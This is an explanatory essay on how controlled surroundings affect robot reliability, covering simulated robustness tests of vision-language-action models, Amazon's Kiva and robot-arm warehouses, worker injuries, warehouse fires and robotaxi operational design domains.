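A researcher can measure how much a fixed condition contributes by letting it vary while keeping everything else the same. Several groups have done this in simulation with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They usually start from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models succeed in over 95% of LIBERO trials. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training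 tasks, with objects moved so little that a viewer would not notice. Standard LIBERO therefore keeps the robot's surroundings nearly constant, more like a factory cell than a kitchen.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven conditions separately and built 10,030 altered versions of the tasks. The table gives results for two Physical Intelligence models. *LIBERO-Plus* tested the older one, π0, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on the whole set three times and averaged the results. The number of versions for each condition comes from *DIVA* (2026).

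| Condition changed | Altered versions | π0 success | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | – | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Arm's starting pose | 1,550 | 6.0% | 75.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 13.8% | 70.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 58.8% | 86.0% |
| Object positions or extra objects | 1,525 | 68.9% | 86.5% |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 79.0% | 87.1% |
| Background and table texture | 1,076 | 81.4% | 95.8% |
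| Lighting | 1,142 | 85.0% | 96.8% |

Changing the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting pose reduced both models' success the most. In the first round of tests by Fei and colleagues, which covered ten models, a new viewpoint lowered success by 62 percentage points on average, a new starting pose by 60, and a new background by 23.

These figures depend on how large a change the designers chose. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. A 75-degree swing is drastic, and there's no obvious way to decide what change in wallpaper would be equally large. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing categories. The model tested there scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% on the altered versions, with the lowest scores again for starting pose (61%) and camera (66%).

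Models also differ in which changes hurt them most. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 scored 98% on standard LIBERO but only 38% with new starting poses, according to Wang and colleagues. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 96% with new starting poses, but 61% with new viewpoints and 58% with new object layouts. The one in *Leap-VLA* (2026) was weakest under extreme lighting (53.5%) and on unfamiliar table textures (55.6%), both at the hardest level of the test. Camera position is probably the most persistent weakness, but a buyer would have to test the particular model.

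An owner can easily keep the two most damaging conditions constant. A bracket holds the camera in place, and a short routine can return the arm to the same pose before every task. A mobile robot's view also depends on where it stops, so it would need a marked parking spot. Object positions are harder to control because they depend on whoever used the room last.

A camera on the robot's wrist provides some of the same stability, because it always shows the gripper from the same angle. In tests by Fei and colleagues, a model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60% of the time when the outside camera was moved to new viewpoints, compared with 17% for a version without the wrist camera. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera completely, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. But the wrist camera has to stay close to its usual pose. In the simulations of *RoboLab* (2026),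 successful runs clustered tightly around that pose, while the outside camera could move more freely.

### Moved objects and ignored instructions

Zhou and colleagues tested three models, with 50 trials per task, and found that moving objects had a much larger effect. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90% to zero. π0.5 did best, with 38% success on one group of tasks. When the researchers increased the distance gradually, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π0.5 at roughly 0.4. Like the width of a chamfer, these distances limit how large an error a policy can absorb.

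The result for object positions is much milder in the table partly because of how Fei and colleagues defined that category. It combines moving the target with adding other objects, and for five of their models the added objects made little difference. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, by contrast, found that clutter did a lot of harm. In LIBERO, the target usually stays where it was during training, so a policy may be able to reach for the right spot without identifying anything.

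Other tests support this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle would have been. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they changed the instruction to ask for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero because the arm tended to carry out the original task.

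A policy that has memorized positions can work well at a fixture, because the fixture makes the memorized position correct. It becomes risky when the fixture is empty or holds the wrong part. An engineer who uses such a policy should probably add a simple sensor to confirm the part is there.

### When several conditions change together

A kitchen rarely changes one thing at a time. Fei and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each combination. Let $s_0$ be the success rate with no change, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{AB}$ the rate with both. If the two changes did their damage independently, we would expect

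$$\frac{s_{AB}}{s_0} = \frac{s_A}{s_0} \times \frac{s_B}{s_0}$$

The covariance used to measure the gap was consistently negative, so pairs of changes did more harm than tests of each change alone would predict.

In an invented example, a policy succeeds 90% of the time normally, 72% in odd lighting and 45% with a moved camera. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed 36% of the time with both changes, but the actual rate might be 25%. Bolting the camera in place would then nearly triple success in odd lighting, from 25% to 72%, but only double it in normal lighting, from 45% to 90%. Fixing one condition can therefore raise success by a larger factor when other conditions are also unusual.

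An alternative to keeping a robot's surroundings constant is to train it on varied scenes. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate with new viewpoints rose from 56% to 93%, and its total score rose from 68% to about 80%. With new starting poses, it improved only from 22% to 30%. The training scenes were altered in the same ways as the test scenes, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of change.

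### What simulation leaves out

These experiments measure the chance of success in each situation, but not how often the situation occurs. A total score on the 10,030 altered versions would predict a robot's success in a real kitchen only if the kitchen produced the same mix of situations.

The designers also drew the variations from lists. LIBERO-Plus takes its extra objects from a set of 416 and its scene textures from a set of 950, so nothing outside those sets can appear. Simulators also approximate friction and contact, so a simulated gripper may hold a wet glass that a real one would drop. The best of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested scored 98.1% on standard LIBERO, which means it failed about once in 50 tries even with every condition close to training. A warehouse operator who wants no more than one failure in 1,000 tries would need a better policy as well as more controlled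 surroundings.

Physical tests are much smaller. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes a procedure that most laboratories could copy. Starting from one setup, the experimenters made one change at a time so they could trace a drop in success to its cause. They moved the object by about 10 cm, put cubes and fruit on the table, switched off the room light, spread a tablecloth, moved the camera, or started the arm from another pose.

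*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports real-robot trials with the camera at a viewpoint not used in training. One task, putting headphones on a stand, requires fine alignment. A policy trained on several viewpoints succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, and a new training method raised that to 14. With the new method, the robot also handled a laptop lid in all 30 trials, probably because the lid is large and its hinge guides the movement, roughly as a chamfer guides a pin into a hole.

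Trials on this scale can reveal only large effects, since even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of about one in ten.

### The case for leaving the world alone

Builders of general-purpose robots argue that people have already arranged the world for human bodies and shouldn't have to rebuild it for machines. Their best argument is the cost of preparation. A fixture and feeder that together cost $30,000 add three cents to the cost of each part if a factory makes a million parts. A family that spent as much on equipment to handle 1,000 cups would pay $30 per cup. A general-purpose robot is expensive to develop, but its maker can spread that cost over every home that buys one.

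Physical Intelligence tested this idea in three real homes that were not in *π0.5*'s training data. Robots with two arms on a wheeled base put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. Each task took about two to five minutes. The researchers averaged ten trials, scoring each by the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes counted as about 50%. The company says the robots succeeded consistently. In separate tests of individual steps, such as moving one object to its proper place, π0.5 completed 83% in familiar cases and 94% in unfamiliar ones. These are good results for new rooms, but partial credit makes them look better than a count of finished chores would.

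One test of π0.5 varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while holding the amount of training data constant. Performance in new mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. At 104, π0.5 did about as well as a comparison model that had also trained on data from the test homes. Knowing the particular room in advance therefore added little, which is evidence against the need to tailor a robot to each home. The test doesn't show whether changing the room would help, because both models faced the same clutter and awkward cupboards.

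π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that were physically hard to open, and spills hidden behind the robot's own arm. Sometimes it opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. A homeowner could remove the first two problems with new handles and hinges, but a change of furniture would not help much with the others.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor that can sometimes do tasks for which the company collected no demonstrations. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company trained a second policy to generate the steps, and the robot could then work without a coach. The same model folded laundry on a pair of industrial arms for which it had no laundry data,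 succeeding about as often as expert human operators using those arms for the first time. The company reports that success often exceeds 90% on tasks from the training data and falls to 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

Results from other developers are less encouraging. Figure's humanoids completed 56% of their chores in unfamiliar homes. *LIVIN* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid on 35 tasks in digital copies of 30 lived-in homes. Ψ₀, a model built for humanoids, completed none of the tasks without extra training. OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra did best in all four groups of tasks, so training on robot data does not guarantee an advantage in an unfamiliar home.

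Commercial use of general models still involves local adaptation and human help. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of an API that lets customers upload their own data and fine-tune its models for their robots. One partner, which folds clothes in homes and laundromats, says in a quote published by Physical Intelligence that its remote specialists have to intervene less often with the newer models. The partner still employs those specialists.

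### Humanoids in prepared cells, and homes prepared for robots

Figure's humanoids at BMW's Spartanburg plant worked in a prepared cell with a welding fixture and added barriers. However, the welding robot would probably have needed the fixture even with a human loader. The humanoids' own task, picking sheets from a rack, varied more than the welding. The pilot therefore gives some support to the claim that humanoids can take over a person's station, but not that the station needs no changes.

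Hospitals have made smaller changes. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) mentions Moxi, a hospital robot that had difficulty with the many kinds of door. Its makers put robot-readable stickers at the doors so it could handle each one correctly. A sticker costs almost nothing and does not get in anyone's way, so it is much easier to accept in a public building than a fence.

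Schneiders and colleagues went much further in their own art installation, where a robot arm played with three cats for six hours a day over twelve days. They designed the whole enclosure for these encounters, with high perches and dens where the cats could retreat, and racks for the robot's toys. The robot offered more than 500 games, but people still had to watch the cats' stress, recover the robot from breakdowns and clean up. The researchers conclude that designing a robot's world matters as much as designing the robot, though it isn't possible to tell from one closely supervised installation how much the enclosure reduced failures.

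Owners of household robots do a modest version of this at home. Before a robot vacuum starts, they pick up socks and charging cables, tuck in the fringe of a rug and put chairs on the table. Many robot mowers need a wire around the edge of the lawn, and gardeners fill in holes and collect fallen branches so that the mower does not get stuck. Owners only have to install the wire once, but they have to clear the floor before each vacuuming.

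## Warehouses built for robots

A warehouse owner can lay out the whole building for robots, while a homeowner who picks up socks for a robot vacuum still has to work around the furniture. Mick Mountz, who had worked at the failed online grocer Webvan, founded Kiva Systems in 2003 to build warehouses where robots carry the shelves to people. Amazon bought the company in 2012 and has since deployed more than a million robots, most of which move shelves or packages.

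Amazon is adding robot arms to the same buildings, and its researchers have published unusually detailed counts of how the arms fail. The buildings therefore show how much a prepared floor helps robots transport goods, and how much harder it is for robots to handle goods than to transport them.

### One order in a Kiva warehouse

*Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, by three of Kiva's leaders (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008), opens with an order for two books at a large online bookseller of the time. Two workers in different parts of the warehouse each collected one of the books, along with books for many other customers. A third worker loaded the books onto a sorting machine, and a fourth put the two in one box.

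In a Kiva warehouse, the books sit in pods, which are shelving units about three feet square. The pods stand in blocks in the middle of the floor, and the workers have stations around the edge. When the order arrives, software assigns it to a station, if possible one that is already filling orders for similar products. It then chooses a pod that holds one of the books, preferably one that is nearby or holds several things the station needs, and a robot to fetch it.

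The software plans the robot's route over a grid of cells with a standard search algorithm. As the robot drives, it estimates its position by dead reckoning, adding up its movements from a known starting point. *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Enright and Wurman, 2011) reports that the robot also has a camera that detects fiducial markers on the floor. When the camera detects a marker, the software looks up the marker's location on a map and calculates the robot's position from where the marker appears in the image.

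The markers matter because errors in dead reckoning grow with distance. Robohub's *Meet the drone that already delivers your packages, Kiva robot teardown* (2016) gives the spacing as 40 inches, or about a metre. If a robot's heading is off by one degree, it will be less than 2 cm off its path when it reaches the next marker and can correct itself. After 100 metres without a marker, it would be about 1.75 metres off, more than the width of a pod.

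The robot drives under the pod, raises it about two inches and carries it to a queue at the station. A laser pointer shows the worker which bin to reach into. The worker takes out the book, scans it and puts it in the customer's box. The robot then carries the pod to another station or parks it in any free space, keeping popular pods closer to the stations. The other book arrives on a different pod, so one person fills the whole order.

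Wurman and colleagues say that the Kiva system typically at least doubles a worker's productivity. At the office supplier Staples, workers using Kiva filled orders more than twice as fast as those using the old conveyors. In a pilot at a candy warehouse, the picker filled five to six times as many orders, but that person had previously driven a forklift from rack to rack. These are Kiva's own figures, and they mostly measure the benefit of no longer walking, so they are weak evidence about how often the robots fail.

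### What the building removes and what it leaves to people

Wurman and colleagues contrast Kiva's robots with those for search and rescue or finding land mines, which were still far from cost-effective because their surroundings were so unpredictable. They say Kiva's design was practical because its robots work in a "controlled, known environment". The table lists four kinds of variety that the design removes, though each can partly return.

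| Source of variety | How the design removes it | How some of it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown layout | A map and a grid of floor markers | Dirt covers a marker |
| People on the floor | Workers stay at stations around the edge | Someone walks in to clear a fault |
| Loads of different shapes | All goods travel in standard pods | Goods fall out of the pods |
| Independent traffic | One system directs all the vehicles | A stopped robot blocks a route |

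The same software can handle some unusual events. During one installation, an electrician had to drive a cherry picker onto the floor to reach the rafters. Kiva's staff marked a large area as closed, and the robots took other routes and kept supplying the stations. It would have been much harder for a robot to recognize the cherry picker and predict where it was going.

People still have to recognize the goods, grasp them and put them in boxes. They also fill the pods when new stock arrives. Enright and Wurman say a typical customer stocks 10,000 to 100,000 or more types of product, none of which the robots have to recognize or grasp.

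Wurman and colleagues also say the system has no single point of failure, because a broken robot does not stop the rest as a broken conveyor would. This is a fair point about the robots, but Robohub reports that servers control each of their moves, so a server or network fault could stop many of them together. Amazon Science says that Hercules, a later model, responds safely if the power or Wi-Fi fails. If that means stopping, it protects people and goods but delays orders. Fortune (2024) joined a press tour of an Amazon warehouse near Nashville that started late because one of the robotic systems was down.

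### Why transport came long before picking

Businesses have used automated vehicles to move large, heavy loads such as rolls of paper since the 1950s. Kiva's first permanent installation opened in 2006. Amazon did not deploy Robin, the first robot arm it designed, in a warehouse until 2022, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Robin handles finished packages, and arms that take individual products from crowded shelves are still rare.

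Pods explain much of this delay. A pod of teddy bears and a pod of hammers look the same from underneath, so the robot can lift both in the same way. It needs only a few actions, such as driving, turning, lifting and lowering. If it drifts slightly, it uses the next marker to correct the error before it matters, and if something goes wrong, it can usually just stop.

A picking robot has to handle whatever is on the shelf. It may have to find a clear plastic packet behind a book, choose where to grip it, and pull it out without bringing the book along. The packet can bend or slip, the robot has no marker to guide corrections to its grip, and stopping the arm does not recover a packet that has fallen.

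Amazon sponsored a robot picking contest in 2015. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could do a harder version of the task at about 400 items an hour with very few errors. By 2015, Kiva's robots had been carrying shelves commercially for nine years.

### Keeping the floor clear

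The robot floor also needs constant upkeep. Emily Stinson studied this at Amazon Robotics for an MIT thesis, *Floor Health Predictive Support for Highly Automated Distribution Centers* (2019). A single floor can be as large as several football fields, with thousands of robots and tens of thousands of cells. Thin elastic bands hold the goods in the pods, but Stinson says products commonly slip out as the pods move.

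A bottle that falls from a high shelf may burst. Robots then drive through the liquid and spread it, sometimes for a long time before anyone notices, and several may break down. Stinson found that most stoppages came from lapses in the prepared environment, namely fallen goods, spills and dirty markers, rather than from hardware and software faults. Amazon had her disguise the data, so we can't use her thesis to estimate how many stoppages to expect per robot or per hour.

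Clearing a fallen item can cause a bigger problem than the item itself. A person has to walk onto the floor, so staff first close a large area to robots, which can cut the floor in half. The remaining routes become congested, and workers at the stations wait for pods. Stinson notes that these problems are worst in the holiday season, when delays probably cost the most, and in new warehouses as their pods fill up.

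It can therefore be better to leave a fallen box until the robots are idle. Amlani (2020), in *Floor entry task prioritization for highly automated fulfillment centers*, built a tool that estimates the benefit of clearing each obstruction and compares it with the disruption of sending someone onto the floor. In a pilot, the share of obstructions that staff left until the robots were idle roughly tripled. Picking stations lost less time than in similar shifts without the tool, by 0.16 to 1.04 standard deviations, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

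Amazon has also made it easier for people to enter while the robots are running. At one California warehouse, 25 to 30 people on a shift wear vests that send their position to the robots. The robots slow down or change route near a wearer, and stop if they get too close, according to an employee quoted on Amazon's website. Hercules also has a forward-facing camera that identifies people, pods and other robots. Amazon still keeps most people off the floor, but the robots now need some ability to cope with the few who enter.

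Traditionally, workers who extended the grid of floor markers had to close part of the floor while they stuck new ones down. The Amazon patent *Automated floor expansion using an unmanned fiducial marker placement unit* (Aggarwal, Adkins and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that applies the markers itself. Another robot can then drive from an old marker to a new one and compare the distance it travelled with the distance on the map. A mismatch suggests a marker is in the wrong place. The patent does not show whether Amazon uses this method, or how often markers are misplaced.

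Traffic becomes a larger concern as the number of robots grows. When Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025, it also introduced DeepFleet, a set of AI models for coordinating the robots' movements. The head of Amazon Robotics compares it to a traffic management system for a congested city (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon claims that DeepFleet cuts the fleet's travel time by 10%. BTW Media points out that the technical paper tests something narrower. It measures how well the models predict robot movements on seven floors over seven days, and does not compare travel times before and after DeepFleet's introduction.

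Amazon's Proteus robot relies less on an empty floor, because it can carry carts through areas where people walk. The original version worked only around loading docks, but a new version is supposed to work across the warehouse and take instructions in ordinary language. In June 2026 the new version was still in laboratory tests, and Amazon expected to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

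### How often the robot arms succeed

Amazon's three best-documented arm systems do different jobs. The figures below come from Amazon's own research, with the two for Robin and picking taken from BTW Media's reporting.

| Job | Attempts counted | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Robin moves finished packages | More than 200 million | 98% |
| Vulcan puts products into pods | 100,000 | 85.9% |
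| Vulcan takes products out of pods | 5,157 | 90.9% |

Robin picks from an untidy pile, but people and machines have already wrapped and labeled everything in it. A cardboard box around a teddy bear helps Robin roughly as a pod helps a transport robot. The box hides the awkward shape and gives the suction cups something flat to hold.

Even so, Robin sometimes loses its grip or picks up two packages at once. In one comparison, a learned program for choosing where to grip raised Robin's success rate from 95.02% to 96.20%, which cut failures by almost a quarter. In a larger trial, Amazon tested each of six methods on about 1.16 million picks, enough to clearly distinguish a difference of a tenth of a percentage point from chance. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) used two million picks to test a way of adjusting grips, in test cells that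 resemble Amazon's warehouses.

These trials count every failed pick equally, but the consequences vary a lot. If the product stays in the container, the robot can try again. If it falls on the floor, a person may have to fetch it, and it may get in the way of other robots. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains that when the robot takes two products, the error continues down the line. In a one-week test of about 17,000 attempts, its method showed a potential reduction of 41% in dropped products but only 2% in double picks, a difference that the overall success rate would not show.

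Stowing, or putting products into pods, is much harder than moving packages. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes Amazon's robot for this job. More than a million different products may pass through one warehouse, and the robot is meant to handle 80% of them. One person can supply three robots, checking each product, removing damaged goods and unsuitable ones such as liquids, and putting the rest on a conveyor with the shortest side vertical.

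The products then sit in a wall with 32 slots. Cameras photograph the pod, and software looks for a product that fits one of the bins. One machine turns the product to the right angle and another pulls the elastic bands aside. The main arm holds the product between two small conveyor belts, pushes other goods out of the way with a thin aluminium plank, and feeds the product into the gap. Hudson and colleagues chose several specialized machines for work a person does with two hands, because each machine can do its own part more reliably.

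In 100,000 attempts, the robot stowed the product correctly 85.86% of the time. In another 9.31%, it failed but kept hold of the product, so it lost only time. It dropped something in 3.77% of attempts and damaged something in 0.24%. The remaining 0.82% had other faults, such as a product sticking out of its bin.

In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 products an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that speed, a robot with these failure rates would drop something about ten times an hour. Hudson and colleagues say Amazon has to focus on reducing such defects before it can use many more of these robots, because people have to clean up after them.

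The elastic bands keep goods from falling into the path of the transport robots, but they make stowing harder because the stowing robot has to move them out of the way. It failed to do so completely in 4.8% of attempts, and these caused 19% of all drops. By these figures, a product was dropped in about 15% of attempts with a badly opened band and about 3% of the others. Sometimes a caught band flung the product back out. When the robot detected an overlapping band, it went ahead anyway, because 60% of those attempts still succeeded and trying took only a few more seconds.

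Free space also makes a large difference. The robot succeeded in 91% of attempts when it used space that was already there, but in only 67% when it first had to push other products aside. Amazon could leave more room in the bins, but then it would need more pods and more floor space to store the same goods. Neat rows of identical boxes would probably be easier for the robot arms. But Amazon spreads products over the pods fairly randomly, which makes its picking and stowing more efficient overall, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon's Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*.

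The 90.9% success rate for the robot that takes products out of pods excludes requests it never attempted. Amazon tested the robot in one working warehouse for about six hours each weekday. In early 2025, it completed 4,690 of 6,561 requests, or 71.5%. It did not attempt 1,246 requests because its software could not find a workable plan, so a person had to pick those products. BTW Media argues that warehouse operators need to know both percentages, and that refusing a risky pick is often the right decision. These refusals leave people at the manual stations with a larger share of awkward products than before.

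Amazon is also restricting where these arms work. FreightWaves reports that Vulcan uses the top and bottom rows of the pods, which people can reach only by climbing a ladder or crouching. Hudson and colleagues estimate that people would stow 4.5% faster if robots filled just the top rows. Infobae reports that Amazon's fleet of robot arms will more than double in 2026 and that the company plans to expand its use of Vulcan in 2027.

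### Injuries at the stations

Keeping people away from the moving shelves should prevent some accidents, but workers can still get hurt at the stations. The news organization Reveal examined records from 28 Amazon warehouses and found that those with robots reported more injuries than those without. The overall rate of serious injuries was more than double the industry average (Fortune, 2019). Amazon replied that comparing it with rivals was misleading because it records injuries "no matter how big or small."

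That reply could explain part of the gap between Amazon and its competitors, but not the gap between Amazon's own robotic and traditional sites, unless those sites also record injuries differently. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, also found higher injury rates at the robotic sites, using data from 2017 to 2020. A US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders concluded in December 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average, but that figure does not isolate the effect of robots.

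An April 2025 study in *ILR Review* found that severe injuries were 40% less common in robotic warehouses than in older ones, but milder injuries such as sprains and strains were 77% more common, according to JawaPos' *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026). Brian Greenwood, one of the researchers, says that robots can set the pace of work. This fits Kiva's design, which presents a worker with a new pod face every six seconds. Wurman and colleagues described that as an advantage, but someone who no longer has to walk may spend the whole shift reaching and twisting.

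Those two percentages can mean more injuries in total, depending on the starting numbers. If an older warehouse had 10 severe and 50 milder injuries a year, a robotic one would have 6 severe and about 89 milder ones. Most people would probably accept some extra sprains to avoid a crushed hand, but accepting 39 extra sprains to avoid four severe injuries is a harder choice. Robotic sites may also differ in age, size and the goods they handle, so the robots may not cause the whole difference.

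Amazon says that its robots take over the most physically risky tasks and improve safety. That may be true of heavy lifting and ladders but not of the picking stations. The company could adjust the pace of work without changing the robots.

### Fires and unprofitable warehouses

The British company Ocado built a denser kind of robot warehouse for groceries. Crates stand in deep stacks under a metal grid, and robots drive on top and pull up the crates they need. There are no aisles, so the building holds a lot of food and people rarely have to go near the robots. The design also puts thousands of battery-powered machines close together above large amounts of plastic and cardboard.

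In February 2019, a fire destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England. Ocado traced it to an electrical fault in a charging unit, which set fire to a robot's plastic lid. In July 2021, three robots collided at its warehouse in Erith, near London, and started another fire. The fire damaged only a small part of the grid, but Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders.

An owner can learn very little about such events from a success rate per pick. A warehouse could retrieve the right crate 99.99% of the time for years and then burn down because of one charger. Crowding the goods and machines together allowed one faulty unit to threaten the whole building, though it did not create the electrical fault. Two fires are too few to estimate how often this will happen, but they are a reason to separate the chargers from the stock and to plan how firefighters will get in.

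Robot warehouses can also work well and still lose money. According to BTW Media, Kiva had sales of $61 million and an operating loss of $62 million between May 2012, when Amazon bought it, and the end of that year. Webvan had earlier spent several hundred million dollars, much of it on a few highly automated warehouses, but did not get its costs low enough to profit from grocery orders.

In November 2025, the American supermarket chain Kroger said it would close three of the automated centres it had built with Ocado and that it expected charges of about $2.6 billion. Kroger said the centres had fallen short of its financial expectations, and analysts largely blamed too few online orders nearby rather than robot failures.

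An example from Wurman and colleagues shows how much the economics depend on demand. They imagine a bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day and replaces 75 workers with 25 workers and about 200 robots. At 2008 wages, this saves $2 million a year. Kiva usually projected that customers would recover their investment in one to three years, which in this case implies a system that costs between $2 million and $6 million. If orders fell by half, the saving would fall to about $1 million, and the more expensive system would take six years to pay for itself, even if its robots were just as reliable as before.

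Outsiders can't do the same calculation for Amazon, because it doesn't report separately what it spends on robots, repairs and the people who clear up after the robots, and it is its own main customer. Amazon hopes to cut the cost of serving customers by 25% in its newest type of warehouse, but that target covers the whole building, including software and layout. The size of the fleet suggests that Amazon finds the transport robots worthwhile, but is much weaker evidence about the arms, most of which are newer and work in fewer places.

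### Driverless trains and mine trucks

Some metros and mines also use automated vehicles in places the public cannot enter. Driverless trains run on their own tracks, often with glass doors at the platform edge, and a central system controls the distance between trains. Autonomous mine trucks follow mapped roads on private land. The mining company Rio Tinto said in January 2018 that its autonomous trucks had moved more than a billion tonnes of material in the decade since trials began, without causing an injury. This is the company's own claim, but it covers a long period of commercial work.

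A closed track keeps out cars and pedestrians, but it does not protect passengers from faults in the train. In June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop, injuring more than a dozen people. Japan's transport safety board found that a broken wire had kept the motors from receiving the command to change direction.

Other accidents have involved a person driving among automated vehicles. In May 2021, a driver in Kuala Lumpur was manually moving an empty metro train after a fault when it hit an automatic train coming the other way. The collision injured more than 200 people. At a mine in Western Australia in 2014, an autonomous truck turned across the path of a manually driven water truck, and they collided. The state's mines regulator found that the water truck's driver had not been fully aware of where the autonomous truck was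 going.

These reports do not give accident rates, so they cannot show whether metros or mines are safer than warehouses, but they do suggest what an operator should test. Amazon's robots are exposed to extra risks when someone walks onto the floor to fetch a fallen box. That person has to know which areas are closed and whether the robots have received the message.

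## Operational design domains and the crash record of robotaxis

A robotaxi company can't prepare a city the way Amazon prepares a warehouse floor, because it doesn't own the streets or control who walks on them. But it can choose where, when and in what weather its cars drive. Engineers write these choices down as the car's operational design domain, or ODD.

### Writing the limits down

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions, including any restrictions, under which a system is "specifically designed to function". Shakeri (2024) objects in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that SAE never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", so two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently.

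BSI's PAS 1883 and the international standard ISO 34503 give engineers a shared vocabulary. Both sort conditions into three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road types, junctions, bridges and tunnels, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, snow, wind, fog, daylight, radio and satellite connections |
| Dynamic elements | Kinds and density of other traffic, the vehicle's own speed |

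Shakeri points out that these groups cover everything a vehicle could meet. An ODD is the part of that world in which a particular vehicle can drive safely, so it may change when engineers change the vehicle's sensors.

The written form of an ODD is a set of statements, each of which compares one attribute with a value. In Shakeri's example, a car may drive only on motorways, only where pedestrians are prohibited, and only at up to 60 km/h. An invented robotaxi service might use these four limits:

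| Attribute | Limit | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped streets in one district, no freeways | Position on a stored map |
| Speed | At most 45 mph | Wheel sensors |
| Weather | Rain of at most 4 mm per hour | Rain sensor and weather reports |
| Time | 6 a.m. to 3 a.m. | Clock |

The car is inside its ODD only when all four statements are true. It controls its own speed and route, so it can normally keep within those limits. It cannot control the rain, so a change in the rain can put even a parked car outside its ODD.

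### From a ride request to a safe stop

Suppose a rider asks this service for a car at 2:30 a.m. The nearest car is five minutes away and the fastest route takes 20 minutes, so the trip would end at 2:55, just before the service closes. But that route uses a freeway, so the software looks for one on ordinary streets. It finds one that takes 32 minutes and refuses the trip because it would end at 3:07. The conditions have to hold until the passenger gets out, so the software can't check them only at the pickup point.

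Another rider sets off at 11 p.m. in light rain. During the trip, the software keeps comparing sensor readings and weather reports with the ODD's limits, a process engineers call ODD monitoring. If the rain passes 4 mm per hour, the car is outside its ODD. A car can turn around at the edge of its map, but it can't drive out of a storm that covers the whole district.

The car then has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and waiting. Amazon's Zoox robotaxis can't hand control to a driver instead, because they have no steering wheel.

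Stopping also takes time. From 45 mph, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes about ten seconds and 100 metres, and the car may need another minute to find a place where it won't block traffic. The operator should therefore start the manoeuvre before the car reaches the limit, perhaps at 3 mm of rain per hour. A larger margin makes it less likely that a cloudburst will exceed the limit while the car is still moving, but it also strands more passengers in rain that the car could have handled.

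### The map is only one of the limits

A geofence enforces only the first row of the example. When a car reaches the boundary, the system stops or redirects it, according to an Infobae article on Tesla's robotaxis.

A robotaxi service area may not include everywhere the cars can drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does not serve Los Angeles International Airport because it is still in talks with the airport, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*. Waymo also needed approval from California's utilities regulator to expand its service areas in the state, and it announced that approval in August 2026, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026).

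A service map can also overstate where the cars operate. After Tesla enlarged its Houston area in October 2026, Ethan McKanna, who runs a website that tracks Tesla's robotaxis, found that the cars would not pick people up in parts of downtown that the map included. He got one quote for a 40-minute ride to go two blocks, according to Off the Kuff's *Tesla expands its robotaxi service map in Houston*. The size of a service area can therefore overstate the cars' ability as well as understate it.

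### Situations that no list contains

None of the four limits above would exclude a mattress in the road, a parade, or the construction worker with a loose stop sign from Koopman's example. Each limit permits a range of values, and many different traffic scenes can occur within those ranges. Adding a rule against mattresses would not help much, because the car would still have to recognize the mattress.

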